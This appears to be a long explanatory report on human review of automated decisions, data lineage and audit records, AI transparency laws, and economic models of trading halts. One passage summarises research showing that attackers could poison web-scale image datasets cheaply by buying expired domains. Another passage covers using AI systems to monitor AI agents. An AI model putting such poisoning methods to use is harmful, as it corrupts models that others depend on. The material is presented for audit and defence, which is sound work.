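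Neither authority sets a minimum time for a review. The EDPS notes that confirming that a photograph shows someone driving takes less time than judging whether the driver is committing an offence. Reviewers' training has to cover how the program reaches its results, how often it errs and which groups it flags most. An Austrian court has ruled that organisations must train and instruct reviewers not to adopt results uncritically.

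Pressure to agree with the system can make human oversight ineffective. The handbook for the Polish job centres stated that the system recorded every change an adviser made. One adviser recalled a trainer warning them not to correct the categories "because the Ministry will check it". The Dutch authority accepts monitoring because organisations need to check their reviewers' work, but it wants reviewers to be free to disagree without being punished for honest mistakes.

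### A reviewer with 90 seconds

At a hypothetical bank, a program recommends refusing certain loans, and a reviewer confirms or overrides each recommendation. The bank expects her to spend 90 seconds on each case, which comes to 280 cases in a seven-hour day. Her screen shows the score, the recommendation, and the applicant's income and debts. She must write a reason for each override, and her manager receives a weekly list of everyone's overrides. Her training lasted a morning and covered how to use the screen.

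One applicant had no income for four months last year. A letter in the file explains that she was on parental leave and has since returned to her job. Opening the file and reading the letter takes two minutes, so the reviewer is behind schedule before starting to assess the application.

She has the formal authority to override the program and access to the relevant information, but she lacks the time to use either. If she spends ten minutes on one case in ten, those 28 cases take 280 of her 420 minutes, which leaves 33 seconds for each of the other 252. She also can't tell which cases deserve the ten minutes, because nobody taught her what the program tends to get wrong. The weekly list discourages overriding, since she has to explain her overrides but not her confirmations.

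A 90-second review could be enough for a narrower task, such as checking whether a misplaced comma has turned a debt of €1,500 into €150,000, but the bank would have trouble calling it meaningful when the decision is whether to grant a loan. Without meaningful review, its refusals would count as solely automated, and the bank would need one of the Article 22 exceptions. If it relied on contract or consent, applicants who asked for human intervention would be entitled to a more thorough review than the first.

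The bank could fix some of this without hiring anyone. It could hide the recommendation until the reviewer has recorded her own view, as both authorities suggest for some tasks. It could also drop the weekly list and plant wrong recommendations among the real ones to see whether she catches them, which her override rate alone would not show. Her caseload would still be too high unless the bank hired more reviewers or had fewer cases reviewed.

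### Every case, a sample or the whole system

Utah is trying out human review of fewer cases in medicine. The Utah Office of AI Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes agreements that adjust an existing rule for one AI product for a limited, supervised period. In one pilot, an AI from Legion handles requests to renew prescriptions, and the Utah Department of Commerce describes three stages of review. A physician must review each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to a pharmacy. Physicians review the next 1,000 after the prescription has gone to the pharmacy, and then only a random sample each month.

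Of these stages, only approval in advance can stop a wrong prescription before it reaches the patient. Reviewing every case afterwards finds the same mistakes, but some patients will already be taking the wrong medicine. Sampling misses most individual mistakes and is mainly useful for finding patterns. Dinsmore's *The Chatbot Will See You Now* reports that the plan in another Utah pilot, with the company Doctronic, was to sample about 10 percent of prescription renewals at random after physicians had verified the first 250 in each class of drug. If the AI makes the same mistake with ten patients, a 10 percent sample has about a 65 percent chance of including at least one of them. If it does, someone must then search for the others.

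The EDPS adds that sampling can be unfair to small groups, because a system may perform badly for people who rarely turn up in the sample. It recommends sampling more heavily where the risk is high or the system's confidence is low.

Starting with full review and loosening it later is sensible, but the early stages can miss rare mistakes. Suppose an AI makes a dangerous mistake with one request in 1,000, at random. The chance that no such mistake occurs is about 78 percent in the first 250 requests and about 29 percent in the first 1,250. Approval in advance would probably end before any physician had seen such a mistake. Legion's AI must also pass a patient to a human clinician immediately if it detects warning signs such as suicidal thoughts or severe side effects, which may catch some rare dangers that the staged review misses.

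The Legion pilot also has pass marks for its first two stages. Physicians must agree with the AI on more than 98 percent of the first 250 requests, which allows at most four disagreements, and on more than 99 percent of the next 1,000. Clear pass marks are better than an official's impression of progress. But agreement is a flawed measure if physicians see the AI's answer first, because automation bias would raise the score and lead them to review less sooner. Asking them to decide some cases before seeing the answer would be a fairer test.

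A human who supervises the whole system is even further removed from individual decisions. She sets limits on what the system may do, watches measures such as error rates and complaints, and changes or stops the system when those measures show a problem. Decisions take effect without her approval, so she can oversee millions of them, but she will notice a fault that affects thousands of people much sooner than one that ruins a single application.

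### Regulators' doubts in 2026

Financial regulators moved towards this last arrangement during 2026. In May, Alexander (2026) reported in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that coordinates financial regulators, thought retaining overall accountability was more important. As Alexander summarises their view, checking individual outputs is an inadequate way to manage the risks of generative AI, and firms must make someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process. Breeden's doubts in June about putting a human in the loop for every action were specifically about AI agents, which she suggested may need more sophisticated governance.

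Their main reason is scale. In its June consultation report, the FSB notes that an agent can take hundreds of steps towards a goal and go wrong at any of them, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI*. If an agent gets each step right 99.9 percent of the time, about a quarter of its 300-step tasks will contain a mistake. A person who sees only the final result may miss it, and spending ten seconds checking each step would take 50 minutes per task. The FSB therefore favours "human-in-command" for agents, in which people set the boundaries, and expects firms to use other AI systems to monitor agents and alert staff.

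Firms had made similar arguments to the Bank of England (2026) at roundtables in late 2025, where participants said that risk management should put more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits on outcomes. Firms have an interest in this conclusion, since they pay for the reviewers. The Bank's *Artificial Intelligence Consortium minutes* (2026) record a stronger reason from one member of the consortium, a forum of industry and academic experts. The member thought that errors may become hard to detect, and that firms may need to monitor a system's individual components in real time instead of its outputs. Reviewers can also use AI to do their reviewing. McClune cites a news report that several contractors who graded answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for doing this.

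The Financial Stability Board (FSB, 2026) proposes keeping individual approval where a single decision can do great damage. For agents that move money, it suggests requiring human approval or two authorisations above a set value. It also suggests that a bank's board might prohibit fully automated decisions in critical areas. These practices are not binding. The FSB presented them as a toolkit rather than an international standard and planned a final version for October.

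One bank in the report shows how individual review can work at scale. Its fraud system monitors more than 80 million signals a day, far too many for people to check, and proposes new rules for detecting fraud. Analysts never see most of the transactions, but they approve every rule before it takes effect, and each of these decisions affects many transactions.

Accuracy is another reason to keep checking cases. *The FSB's Sound Practices for Responsible AI Adoption* (Freas, Werry and Simon, 2026) describes a bank whose AI drafts credit proposals in 15 minutes instead of more than a day but extracts only about 80 percent of financial data correctly. If a proposal uses ten such figures and the errors are independent, only about one proposal in nine will have all ten correct. Checking a sample would confirm that the tool is unreliable but would not correct the proposals outside the sample.

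Individual review can also do more than catch the machine's errors. Utah's Medical Licensing Board asked the state to suspend the Doctronic pilot in April 2026, three months after it began. It argued that patients who renew medicines without an assessment may stay on outdated treatment for months or years (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). The Utah Department of Commerce replied in its *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) that physicians were still approving every renewal before it reached a pharmacy and that reviewers scored any disagreement with the AI for risk. This reply addresses unsafe renewals better than it addresses outdated treatment. A physician who checks the AI's paperwork may correctly agree that a renewal is safe, but never have the conversation in which she would have offered the patient a better treatment.

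Article 22 also limits the regulators' preferred approach in the EU, because it applies to each decision about a person, however well someone supervises the system. A bank that replaced its loan reviewers with a human in command would be making solely automated decisions. The contract exception would allow this if the bank met the necessity test, but any applicant could then ask for a human to intervene in her case. The bank would still need reviewers with the authority and time to change the result, though only for applicants who asked.

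## Data lineage and how auditors use it

A reviewer who reopens a refusal months later needs authority, time and a record of data lineage. Auditors use this record to trace a bad decision to its cause, and then to find the other decisions that went wrong for the same reason.

### How to build the record

In 2013 the World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, published *PROV-DM*, a general format for such records. It describes a history in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing such as a data file, a trained model or a decision. An activity, such as cleaning a file or training a model, uses or produces entities. An agent is a person, organisation or program that bears responsibility. Fixed relations connect them: an activity "used" an entity, an entity "was generated by" an activity, and an activity "was associated with" an agent. The format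 is not specific to AI. Dublin Core, which maintains standards for describing documents, lists genomics and journalism among the fields that can extend it.

Suppose the housing agency also scores new applications with a model trained on past claims, and refuses any application that scores above 80. Its record of one refusal might look like this:

| Entity | Activity that generated it | What the activity used | Agent |
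|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset, version 12 | Cleaning and labelling, 3 March | Archive of past claims; city building register | Data team |
| Model, version 7 | Training, 20 March | Dataset, version 12; training program | Data team |
| Refusal 5512 | Scoring, 4 May | Model, version 7; application file | Benefits office |

The data team saves every change to a dataset as a new version and keeps the old one, because overwriting it would erase the record of what the model learned from. The team also keeps every version of a model, along with the code and settings of each training run.

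Somebody could swap a file without changing its version number. A cryptographic hash, a short string that a formula calculates from the file's entire content, makes such a swap detectable. SHA-256, a common formula, always produces a string written as 64 characters. Changing one rent in the file from 640 to 460 euros produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to make another file with the same string. An auditor who already holds the hash can recalculate it from the file the agency gives her and check whether the two match.

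The decision log links these records to decisions about individual people. Each entry records the time, the hash of the application file, the model version, the score and anything a caseworker did afterwards. An entry can also include the hash of the previous entry, so that altering an old entry breaks the match with the next one. The agency could still alter an entry and recalculate all the hashes that follow. To guard against this, it can regularly deposit the latest hash with an outside party.

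### Tracing one wrong refusal

The model gives Irena Novak's application a score of 86, the agency refuses it, and she appeals. The auditor begins with her refusal, number 5512.

The hash in the log matches the stored application, and when the auditor reruns version 7 on it, the score is 86 again. Novak's income, rent and address are all correct, so the fault is not in her file. The auditor then tries the previous model, version 6, which scores the same file at 41.

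According to the training records, both versions used the same code and settings. Version 6 was trained on dataset 11 and version 7 on dataset 12, which adds 900 recent claims. Sixty of the added claims come from converted buildings, and the data team's labelling program marked 48 of those, all from 12 Canal Street, as fraud.

The labelling program marks claims as fraudulent when several households claim rent for one dwelling. The city's building register lists 12 Canal Street as a single home, but it is a former warehouse with 48 flats, so the program labelled 48 honest tenants as fraudulent. The model learned from those labels to associate living in a converted building with fraud, and it applied that pattern to Novak, who has never lived in Canal Street.

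The auditor has traced a path from the register to the refusal, but this does not yet prove that the entry caused the refusal. To test this, she has the agency correct the entry, rebuild the dataset and retrain the model, changing nothing else. Novak now scores 43. Training is partly random, so the auditor repeats it with different random starting points and gets scores between 40 and 47.

Then she follows the links forwards. Dataset 12 went into only one model, version 7, which scored 6,200 applications before the agency withdrew it. When the agency rescores them with the corrected model, the scores of 131 refused applications fall to 80 or below. The agency can reopen the other 130 cases without waiting for appeals. The Canal Street tenants need a separate correction, because the archive still lists them as fraud cases and the next model will use the archive. The register also sends copies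 to the tax office and the water company. The agency's records don't cover what either did with the entry, so the auditor has to ask them.

### Records under the AI Act

The AI Act's record-keeping duties for high-risk systems, like its oversight duties, begin in December 2027 at the earliest. Article 10 requires providers to manage how they collect, label and clean data, and to know its origin and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. The datasets must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete. Article 11 requires technical documentation before a system goes on the market. Annex IV lists what it must contain, including where the training data came from and how it was selected, labelled and cleaned.

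Article 12 requires systems to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. For most systems, the article doesn't specify what the logs must contain. The appliedAI Institute, a German non-profit, suggests giving every dataset and every training run its own identifier. Such identifiers allowed the auditor to compare versions 6 and 7. Article 12 is stricter about remote biometric identification, for which logs must show when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, what input led to a match, and who verified the result.

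Providers must keep the documentation for ten years after the system goes on the market, but the minimum for logs is six months. The same minimum applies to deployers for logs under their control, according to datenschutz notizen, a German data-protection blog. An agency that kept logs for only six months could delete the entry for Novak's refusal in early November. If she appealed in December, the auditor would still have the description of version 7 but no proof of what it had scored, and no list of the other 130 people. The Act also requires the period to suit the system's purpose, so a benefits agency has good reason to keep logs for as long as people can contest its decisions. Other laws, especially on data protection, can change the period.

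### What developers must tell the public

The AI Act also requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and providers of older models have until August 2027 to comply. Under the Commission's template, providers name large public datasets and, for scraped websites, list the top 10 percent of domains by amount of content. Smaller companies may list fewer. A newspaper can learn from the summary that a provider used its site, but not which articles, and the owner of a small blog will probably learn nothing.

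California's AB 2013, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to post a "high-level summary" of their training datasets. They must disclose the sources or owners, the rough number of data points, any cleaning or processing, whether the data includes copyrighted or personal material, and whether they bought or licensed it. The AI company xAI sued in December 2025, arguing that the law would force it to give away trade secrets. A developer's choice of sources is hard for competitors to copy from outside, but the phrase "high-level" lets developers describe their data in broad categories. This protects the secrets but makes the summaries difficult to check.

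Neither law would let an outsider repeat the Novak audit, because the summaries they require don't have to link specific records to specific model versions. Voluntary disclosure has not filled the gap. The average score in the December 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic rating of major AI developers, was 40 out of 100, down from 58 a year earlier. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The fall is partly due to the researchers' stricter criteria, and the scores predate California's law.

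### Two compliant banks out of 31

Banks have been under pressure to trace their data for much longer. In the financial crisis that began in 2007, many could not quickly work out how much they stood to lose if a particular firm failed, because each branch and subsidiary kept its own records. The Basel Committee, an international body of bank supervisors, responded in January 2013 with principles for risk data known as BCBS 239. Eleven of them apply to banks and cover matters such as governance, completeness, accuracy and speed. A bank that reports €4 billion in property loans should be able to break the figure down into the loans behind it.

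The Basel Committee's *Progress in adopting the Principles for effective risk data aggregation* (2023) has the latest count. National supervisors rated 31 of the world's most important banks on a scale of 1 to 4, using data from June 2022. Only two banks complied fully with every principle, seven years after they were all expected to, and there was no principle that all 31 fully met. The average rating rose by just 0.03 points between 2019 and 2022, according to figures from the accounting firm PwC reproduced by GARP (2026), an association of risk managers.

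These ratings are a rough guide to lineage. Most banks were "largely compliant" on most principles, meaning they needed only minor work. The Basel Committee also warns that some ratings may have changed because supervisors looked more closely. It reports that "several" banks lacked complete lineage but gives no number. The Basel Committee's *Implementation of the Principles for effective risk data aggregation and risk reporting* (2026) gives no number either, and still describes lineage as challenging. Old systems and scattered data are part of the reason. Lineage also changes whenever a bank changes its systems, so last year's lineage map may be out of date.

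The European Central Bank (ECB), which supervises the euro area's largest banks, has inspected them more closely. Its *Report on the Thematic Review* (2018) found that none of the 25 banks reviewed had fully implemented the principles. From 2022 the ECB sent inspectors to about a third of the banks it supervises directly. Its *Sound risk data reporting* (2025) lists insufficient lineage among the main findings, along with manual corrections that banks keep repeating because they do not fix errors at their source. The housing agency would have the same problem if it overturned Novak's refusal without correcting the register. In a separate 2024 exercise, 105 banks assessed themselves, and on the whole they did not claim to fully meet the ECB's expectations.

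In its annual report for 2025, the ECB still found insufficient progress, though it said three years of pressure had brought gradual gains, such as senior managers taking responsibility for the work. Banks that miss their deadlines can now face recurring penalty payments until they comply.

Banks object to how much detail lineage requires. Bankenverband (2026), the association of Germany's private banks, points out that the ECB's own guide allows flexibility in the level of detail, provided that the choice is fit for purpose and well documented. This is reasonable, since tracing every field in every system would be expensive and some fields influence no decision. But it depends on banks choosing the right fields, and the ECB's inspectors found that some banks had set the scope too narrowly and left out material risks.

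### Missing licences in training datasets

AI developers often use datasets that other people assembled from older ones. In 2023 the Data Provenance Initiative, a volunteer group of researchers, audited more than 1,800 text datasets used for fine-tuning, the extra training that adapts a language model to particular tasks. The group traced each dataset to its sources and compared its licence with the information on popular hosting sites. The sites listed no licence for more than 70 percent of the datasets, and more than half of the licences they did list were wrong.

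A larger 2024 audit by the same group covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third had restrictive licences of their own, but more than 80 percent of the source content in widely used datasets was subject to non-commercial restrictions. A developer who checked only a dataset's own licence could easily miss restrictions on its sources.

Permission can also change. In *Consent in Crisis*, also from 2024, the initiative examined the instructions that 14,000 web domains give to crawlers, the programs that collect web pages. Within about a year, websites had closed off more than 28 percent of the most actively maintained sources in C4, a widely used web dataset. A useful record therefore needs the page's address, the date of collection and the permissions in force on that date.

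The datasets in use have changed since those audits, and newer evidence suggests that outsiders can now see less of the training data. In November 2025 Shayne Longpre, who leads the initiative, and colleagues published *Economies of Open Intelligence*, an analysis of 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from the hosting site Hugging Face. They found that disclosure of training data was declining. In 2025, models that come with weights but without training data overtook fully open ones for the first time. The analysis excludes closed models, such as those behind the main commercial chatbots, whose training data outsiders generally cannot inspect.

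### New York's hiring audits

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers to commission an independent bias audit each year if an automated tool substantially assists their decisions on hiring or promotion. They must publish a summary and notify candidates. The auditor calculates an impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If a tool selects 30 of 100 women and 40 of 100 men, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio. It also doesn't require the auditor to trace the training data, so an employer may learn that its tool favours men without learning why.

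In the law's first months, Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers for *Null Compliance* (2024). They found only 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law. Some use no tool that the law covers, and the rest can decide for themselves that their tool does not "substantially assist" decision-making, a judgement nobody outside the company can check.

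In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city's enforcement. The responsible city department had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 potential cases among the same companies. The department had also relied on complaints, and received only two in two years. Rejected candidates rarely know that a program scored them, so they are unlikely to complain. A decision log would help an inspector more than another published ratio, because it would show how often managers departed from the tool's ranking.

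### The trading record that followed the Flash Crash

After the Flash Crash of May 2010, American regulators took nearly five months to publish a full reconstruction of that afternoon's trading. Exchanges and brokers kept separate records in different formats, and no single record followed an order from one firm to the next. The SEC responded in 2012 with a rule requiring the exchanges to build the Consolidated Audit Trail, and it approved their plan in 2016. The SEC describes the trail as a record of every order across all markets, from inception through routing to cancellation, modification or execution. In the W3C format, each order is an entity, each routing step an activity and each broker an agent.

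The SEC estimated in 2016 that the consolidated audit trail would cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but its 2025 budget exceeded $248 million, according to the law firm Katten. The SEC (2026) attributes part of the increase to far higher trading volumes than it had expected. Building the system had already cost more than $500 million, according to Accounting Today's *SEC reduces cost of consolidated audit trail*. In July 2025 a federal appeals court struck down the order that set who pays for it.

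Savings have reduced the 2026 budget to about $156 million, but some of them make the record less complete. In March 2026 the SEC approved a change that lets the operators delete data older than three years and allows more time for processing, according to RegAlert's *SEC Approves Amendment to NMS Plan to Further Reduce Costs* (2026). Investigators of a fraud that began four years ago may find that the data from its first year has been deleted.

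A database of every investor's trades also worries law-abiding people. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* presents the securities industry's complaints, including cost, privacy and the risk of data theft. PolicyRisk's *SEC Probes Audit Trails* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the SEC allowed the system to stop collecting names, addresses and many other personal details. Investigators can still ask a broker who is behind an account. This adds a step to each inquiry, but a thief who broke into the database would get much less personal information.

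In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take over the system from the 29 exchanges and associations that run it and to pay for it with money from Congress, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Firms would report much the same data as before, and they can comment on the proposal until 25 January 2027. The proposal would also require most business clocks to be within 50 milliseconds of federal time. If one firm's clock runs 50 milliseconds fast and another's 50 milliseconds slow, two events almost a tenth of a second apart can appear in the wrong order. Trading programs react much faster than that, so even this record cannot always show which firm acted first.

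### Orders to delete a model

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has used a penalty that depends on data lineage. When a company has trained a model on unlawfully obtained data, the FTC can demand that it delete both. Everalbum, a photo storage company, had extracted faces from its customers' pictures and combined them with public datasets to develop face recognition. Its 2021 settlement required it to delete any model developed even partly with those pictures. A 2022 settlement required WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, to destroy algorithms built on data from children whose parents had not consented. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed in 2023 to delete face-recognition images and the products built on them, and to direct third parties to do the same.

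To comply, a company has to trace forwards, as the auditor did from Canal Street. Suppose it has ten models. Two were trained on a dataset containing the unlawful photographs, and a third started from a copy of one of those two. If the company has a good record of this, it can delete those three models and keep the other seven. Otherwise, it must delete all ten or ask the FTC to accept a guess about which ones are affected.

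Lineage records thus protect a careful company, but they also give a careless one a reason not to keep them, since they could prove which of its models must be deleted. Regulators can counter this by presuming that a model was built on unlawful data unless its owner can show otherwise. That would be harsh on the developer of a large language model if only a tiny share of the training data was unlawful, and the developer would certainly call it disproportionate. The models in these three settlements were far smaller.

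### False entries, shifting web pages and secrets

Every link in the Novak record was in place and every hash matched, but the register entry was false. A matching hash shows only that the file hasn't changed since the hash was calculated. Data of known origin can still be flawed, as when a well-documented survey leaves out half the population, and a file of unknown origin may be accurate. Auditors therefore have to check some entries against what they describe, in this case by going to Canal Street and counting the doorbells.

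Web data is harder to trace because many large image datasets are lists of links, and the pages behind the links change. Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed how an attacker could exploit this in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023). Some of the listed domains had expired, and anyone could buy them and put up different images. They calculated that an attacker could have controlled 0.01 percent of either of two popular datasets for $60. The record would still have shown the correct address for every image. Checking each image against a stored hash would expose the swap, but it would also reject images that had changed harmlessly, such as those a site had resized.

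If a developer publishes its training data, outsiders can search it. OLMoTrace, a tool that the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, can within seconds find exact matches between phrases in an answer from one of the institute's own language models and the trillions of words of text it was trained on. A match shows that the model could have learned the phrase from that document, though it may also have learned it from many others.

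Outsiders who can't see the training data can only test the model. In membership inference, testers estimate whether a model was trained on a particular text, for instance from how confidently it predicts the words. Jamie Hayes and colleagues tested strong versions of the method on language models in 2025. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, their results stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. An author who suspects that a model was trained on her novel would be unlikely to win a case with such weak evidence.

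A cooperative developer can prove more. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a procedure in which the developer hands over its data, its settings and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The verifier picks a few intervals, repeats the training between one saved copy and the next, and compares the results. She also checks whether the saved copies predict best the data they were reportedly trained on most recently, as models tend to do. A false account of the data or its order should leave a mismatch. The procedure caught a wide range of attempts to cheat, but it could miss a small batch of hidden data if the verifier repeated only other intervals.

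This check requires the developer to show its data to someone, which raises the problem of secrecy again. The records in the Novak audit contain people's addresses and benefit claims, and publishing them would harm the tenants the audit was meant to help. The AI Act deals with this by giving different readers different access. The public sees a summary of a general-purpose model's training content, while the detailed documentation of a high-risk system goes to the authorities.

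Cryptographers are working on a way to check training without revealing the data. A zero-knowledge proof shows a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, so a developer could use one to prove that it trained a model on a dataset with a certain hash. Kasra Abbaszadeh and colleagues built such a system in 2024. Producing the proof took about 15 minutes per training step for an image model with 10 million parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). At that speed, 10,000 steps would take more than three months, and large language models have thousands of times as many parameters.

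## Models and laboratory tests of trading halts

Even a record of every order cannot show how far prices would have fallen without a halt. Market-wide halts are also so rare that it is hard to test them reliably, as the UK Government's *Stock market circuit breakers* points out. Economists have therefore turned to mathematical models, simulated traders and laboratory markets, where they can run the same market with and without a halt rule. The results differ mainly because the studies make different assumptions about who is selling, why buyers stay away and what traders learn during the pause.

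### How a pause can bring buyers back

Suppose a pension fund sells a large block of shares and the price drops from $40 to $36 in ten minutes. A patient investor who still thinks the shares are worth $40 can send a market order, which buys at whatever price is available when it arrives. In a fast market that might be $35, or $41 if many others are also buying. She can instead send a limit order to buy at $35 or less. But if the company then announces bad news, faster traders will sell to her at $35 before she can cancel, and the shares may be worth only $30.

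This uncertainty is the basis of the best-known theoretical case for halts, which Greenwald and Stein (1991) made in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers*. Neither kind of order lets traders use all the information needed for the market to reach the right price. Buyers hold back when they don't know at what price their orders will fill, so a large enough wave of selling can push the price far below what the shares are worth. A pause gives these buyers time to gather, as the Brady task force had hoped, and they all pay the same price in the reopening auction.

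The argument assumes that willing buyers exist and that only the risk of getting a bad price keeps them away. A pause does much less good if buyers have no cash, or if the price is falling because the company is worth less. Greenwald and Stein claim only that properly designed halts "may help". Halts could also do harm on ordinary days. *A survey on the magnet effect of circuit breakers in financial markets* (Sifat and Mohamad, 2020) describes an argument that informed traders will watch prices less closely if they know a halt will alert them to trouble, so fewer of them would be ready to buy before the halt.

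### The rush to sell before a halt

Subrahmanyam (1994) argues in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* that traders who fear being locked in by a halt trade earlier than they would like, which can make prices more volatile. This is the reasoning behind the magnet effect, the tendency of a price to move faster towards a halt threshold because traders expect the halt.

For example, a fund might have to sell shares today to pay investors who are leaving. Selling everything at once would push the price down and cost the fund 0.5 percent. Selling gradually over the afternoon would cost only 0.2 percent if the market stayed open. If trading halted before the fund had sold its shares, it would have to borrow in a hurry and sell later at a worse price, which would cost 3 percent. If the chance of a halt is p, the expected cost of selling gradually is 0.2(1 − p) + 3p percent, or 0.2 + 2.8p. This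 exceeds 0.5 once p passes about 11 percent, and the fund would then sell at once.

Other funds will have different breaking points, depending on how much a halt would cost them:

| Fund | Cost if a halt catches it | Sells at once when the chance of a halt passes |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 percent | 6 percent |
| B | 3 percent | 11 percent |
| C | 2 percent | 17 percent |

Suppose bad news raises the chance of a halt from 4 to 7 percent. Fund A sells, which pushes the index closer to the threshold and raises the chance to 12 percent. Fund B then sells, which raises the chance to 18 percent, and this makes fund C sell too. The news alone would have made only fund A sell.

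The size of this effect depends mostly on how much a halt costs the traders caught in it. If trading resumes after 15 minutes with plenty of buyers, being caught might cost fund B 0.6 percent instead of 3 percent. The fund would then wait to sell until the chance of a halt passed 75 percent. So if halts attract buyers, as Greenwald and Stein expect, halts also weaken the magnet effect, because sellers have less reason to fear being caught in one.

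Subrahmanyam also models a large market and a smaller one that halt together. Some traders move to the smaller market, so price swings and liquidity (the ease of trading without moving the price) decline on the large market and increase on the small one. An exchange that looked only at its own prices might conclude that its halt rule had calmed trading when some of it had moved to the other market.

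In later work summarised by Sifat and Mohamad, Subrahmanyam suggests making halts partly random so that traders can't plan around a known threshold. Exchanges would then lose the protection a published threshold gives them against accusations of bias.

### Optimists, pessimists and borrowed money

Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, find a magnet effect even without a fund that has to sell by a deadline. An earlier draft by Chen, Petukhov and Wang (2017) sets out the mechanism. Two groups of investors trade a single stock that pays one dividend at the end of the day. News during the day changes the dividend's likely size. In the draft's main example, the optimists, who start with 90 percent of the wealth, judge the dividend's prospects correctly. The pessimists expect its growth over the day to be 2 percentage points lower. Trading stops for the rest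 of the day if the price falls 5 percent from the open.

While the market is open, the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy more stock than their own money would cover. The pessimists sell short, meaning they sell borrowed shares, hoping to buy them back at a lower price.

A halt makes it dangerous to buy stock with borrowed money or to sell it short. An investor who buys $200 of stock with $100 of her own and $100 of borrowed money loses everything if the price halves. In an open market she can sell some stock as the price falls and repay part of the loan. During a halt she can't sell, while news about the dividend keeps arriving. In the model, each investor's satisfaction is the logarithm of final wealth, which falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so nobody will accept even a tiny chance of ruin. The stock could also lose any fraction of its value during the halt. The optimists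 therefore have to repay all their loans by the moment trading stops, and the pessimists have to close their short positions. Both groups end up with all their wealth in stock, and neither borrows or lends.

This changes who sets the price. Suppose the optimists value a share at $100 and the pessimists at $98.50. In an open market the price P is an average weighted by each group's share of total wealth, w:

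1/P = w(optimists)/100 + w(pessimists)/98.50

If the optimists have 90 percent of the wealth, the price is about $99.85. At the halt they can no longer borrow to buy the pessimists' share of the stock, so the price has to fall to $98.50, the lower of the two valuations, before the pessimists will put all their wealth into stock. It falls this far however little the pessimists own.

The halt lowers the price more when pessimists hold less of the wealth. If each group had half the wealth, the open-market price would be about $99.24 and would fall by only 74 cents, instead of $1.35.

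Near the threshold, bad news lowers the price both because it reduces the expected dividend and because it moves the price towards the pessimists' valuation. In Chen and colleagues' draft, volatility at the threshold reaches 6 percent a day when a quarter of the trading day has passed, whereas without the rule it never rises much above 3.2 percent. Three quarters of the way through the day, it reaches 4.5 percent, because a halt would lock traders in for less time.

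The published paper also predicts that returns become more negatively skewed as a halt approaches, meaning that large falls become more likely relative to large rises. It predicts a jump in trading volume too, as would be expected if optimists are selling to repay loans while pessimists buy back the shares they sold short.

Higher volatility makes the price more likely to reach the threshold within the next 10, 30 or 90 minutes than it would be without the rule. A regulator who counts how often prices fell 5 percent before the rule existed will therefore underestimate how often the rule will stop trading. The draft's halts prevent some of the worst days, when the highest and lowest prices are more than 6.5 percent apart, but they produce more days with a gap of 4.5 to 6.5 percent.

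### How far the result depends on the assumptions

The draft also includes a version of the model in which the dividend moves in 500 small steps and can lose at most 49 percent of its starting value in a day. Investors can then keep some loans through a halt without risking ruin. Halts still lower the price and raise volatility when the optimists start with 30 or 60 percent of the wealth, but they do the opposite when the optimists start with 90 percent, the share used in the main example. With that much wealth, the optimists need to borrow only about 11 cents for each dollar of their own to hold all the stock, so the price at the halt reflects their opinion instead of the pessimists'. The draft's most dramatic figures therefore depend on the assumption that the stock could lose practically all its value before trading resumes.

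The length of the halt matters too. The first two levels of the American rule stop trading for only 15 minutes. If daily volatility is 3 percent, a typical price move in that time is about 0.6 percent, which gives borrowers far less reason to sell everything they bought on credit.

The model also assumes a market that works perfectly, so a halt has no fault to correct. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy notes that halts do better in models with more realistic features, such as traders with unequal information. Chen and colleagues present their model as a benchmark to which others can add such faults.

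A model with one stock can't show how a halt set off by one part of the market affects the rest. A seminar abstract from SUSTech, a university in Shenzhen, describes a version with several stocks, in which index-based halts spread crashes and volatility between otherwise unrelated companies. If falling bank shares pull the index towards the threshold for a halt, the owners of a brewery's shares also risk being unable to sell, so they have a reason to sell early even though there is no bad news about the brewery.

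### A test with seven years of futures prices

Chen and colleagues checked their predictions against 2013–2020 prices of E-mini S&P 500 futures, heavily traded contracts that closely follow the index. As Vereckey reports in *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*, they measured how far the market was from the nearest halt threshold at each moment, which let them use data from days without a halt. As the market approached the threshold, volatility rose at an increasing rate, trading volume rose, and returns became more negatively skewed.

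All of this fits the model, but the distance to the threshold is closely tied to the size of the day's fall. A market that has lost 6 percent since yesterday would be volatile and heavily traded even without a halt rule. The acceleration close to the threshold is better evidence of a magnet effect than the general rise in volatility, though panic alone can also cause acceleration. Comparing equally large falls under different thresholds would provide stronger evidence.

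### When stopping trade makes people better off

The 2017 draft concludes that halts reduce welfare because they prevent investors from sharing risk. For instance, an employee with most of her savings in her employer's shares may want to sell some to an investor who can bear the risk more easily. A halt delays this trade, which would benefit both.

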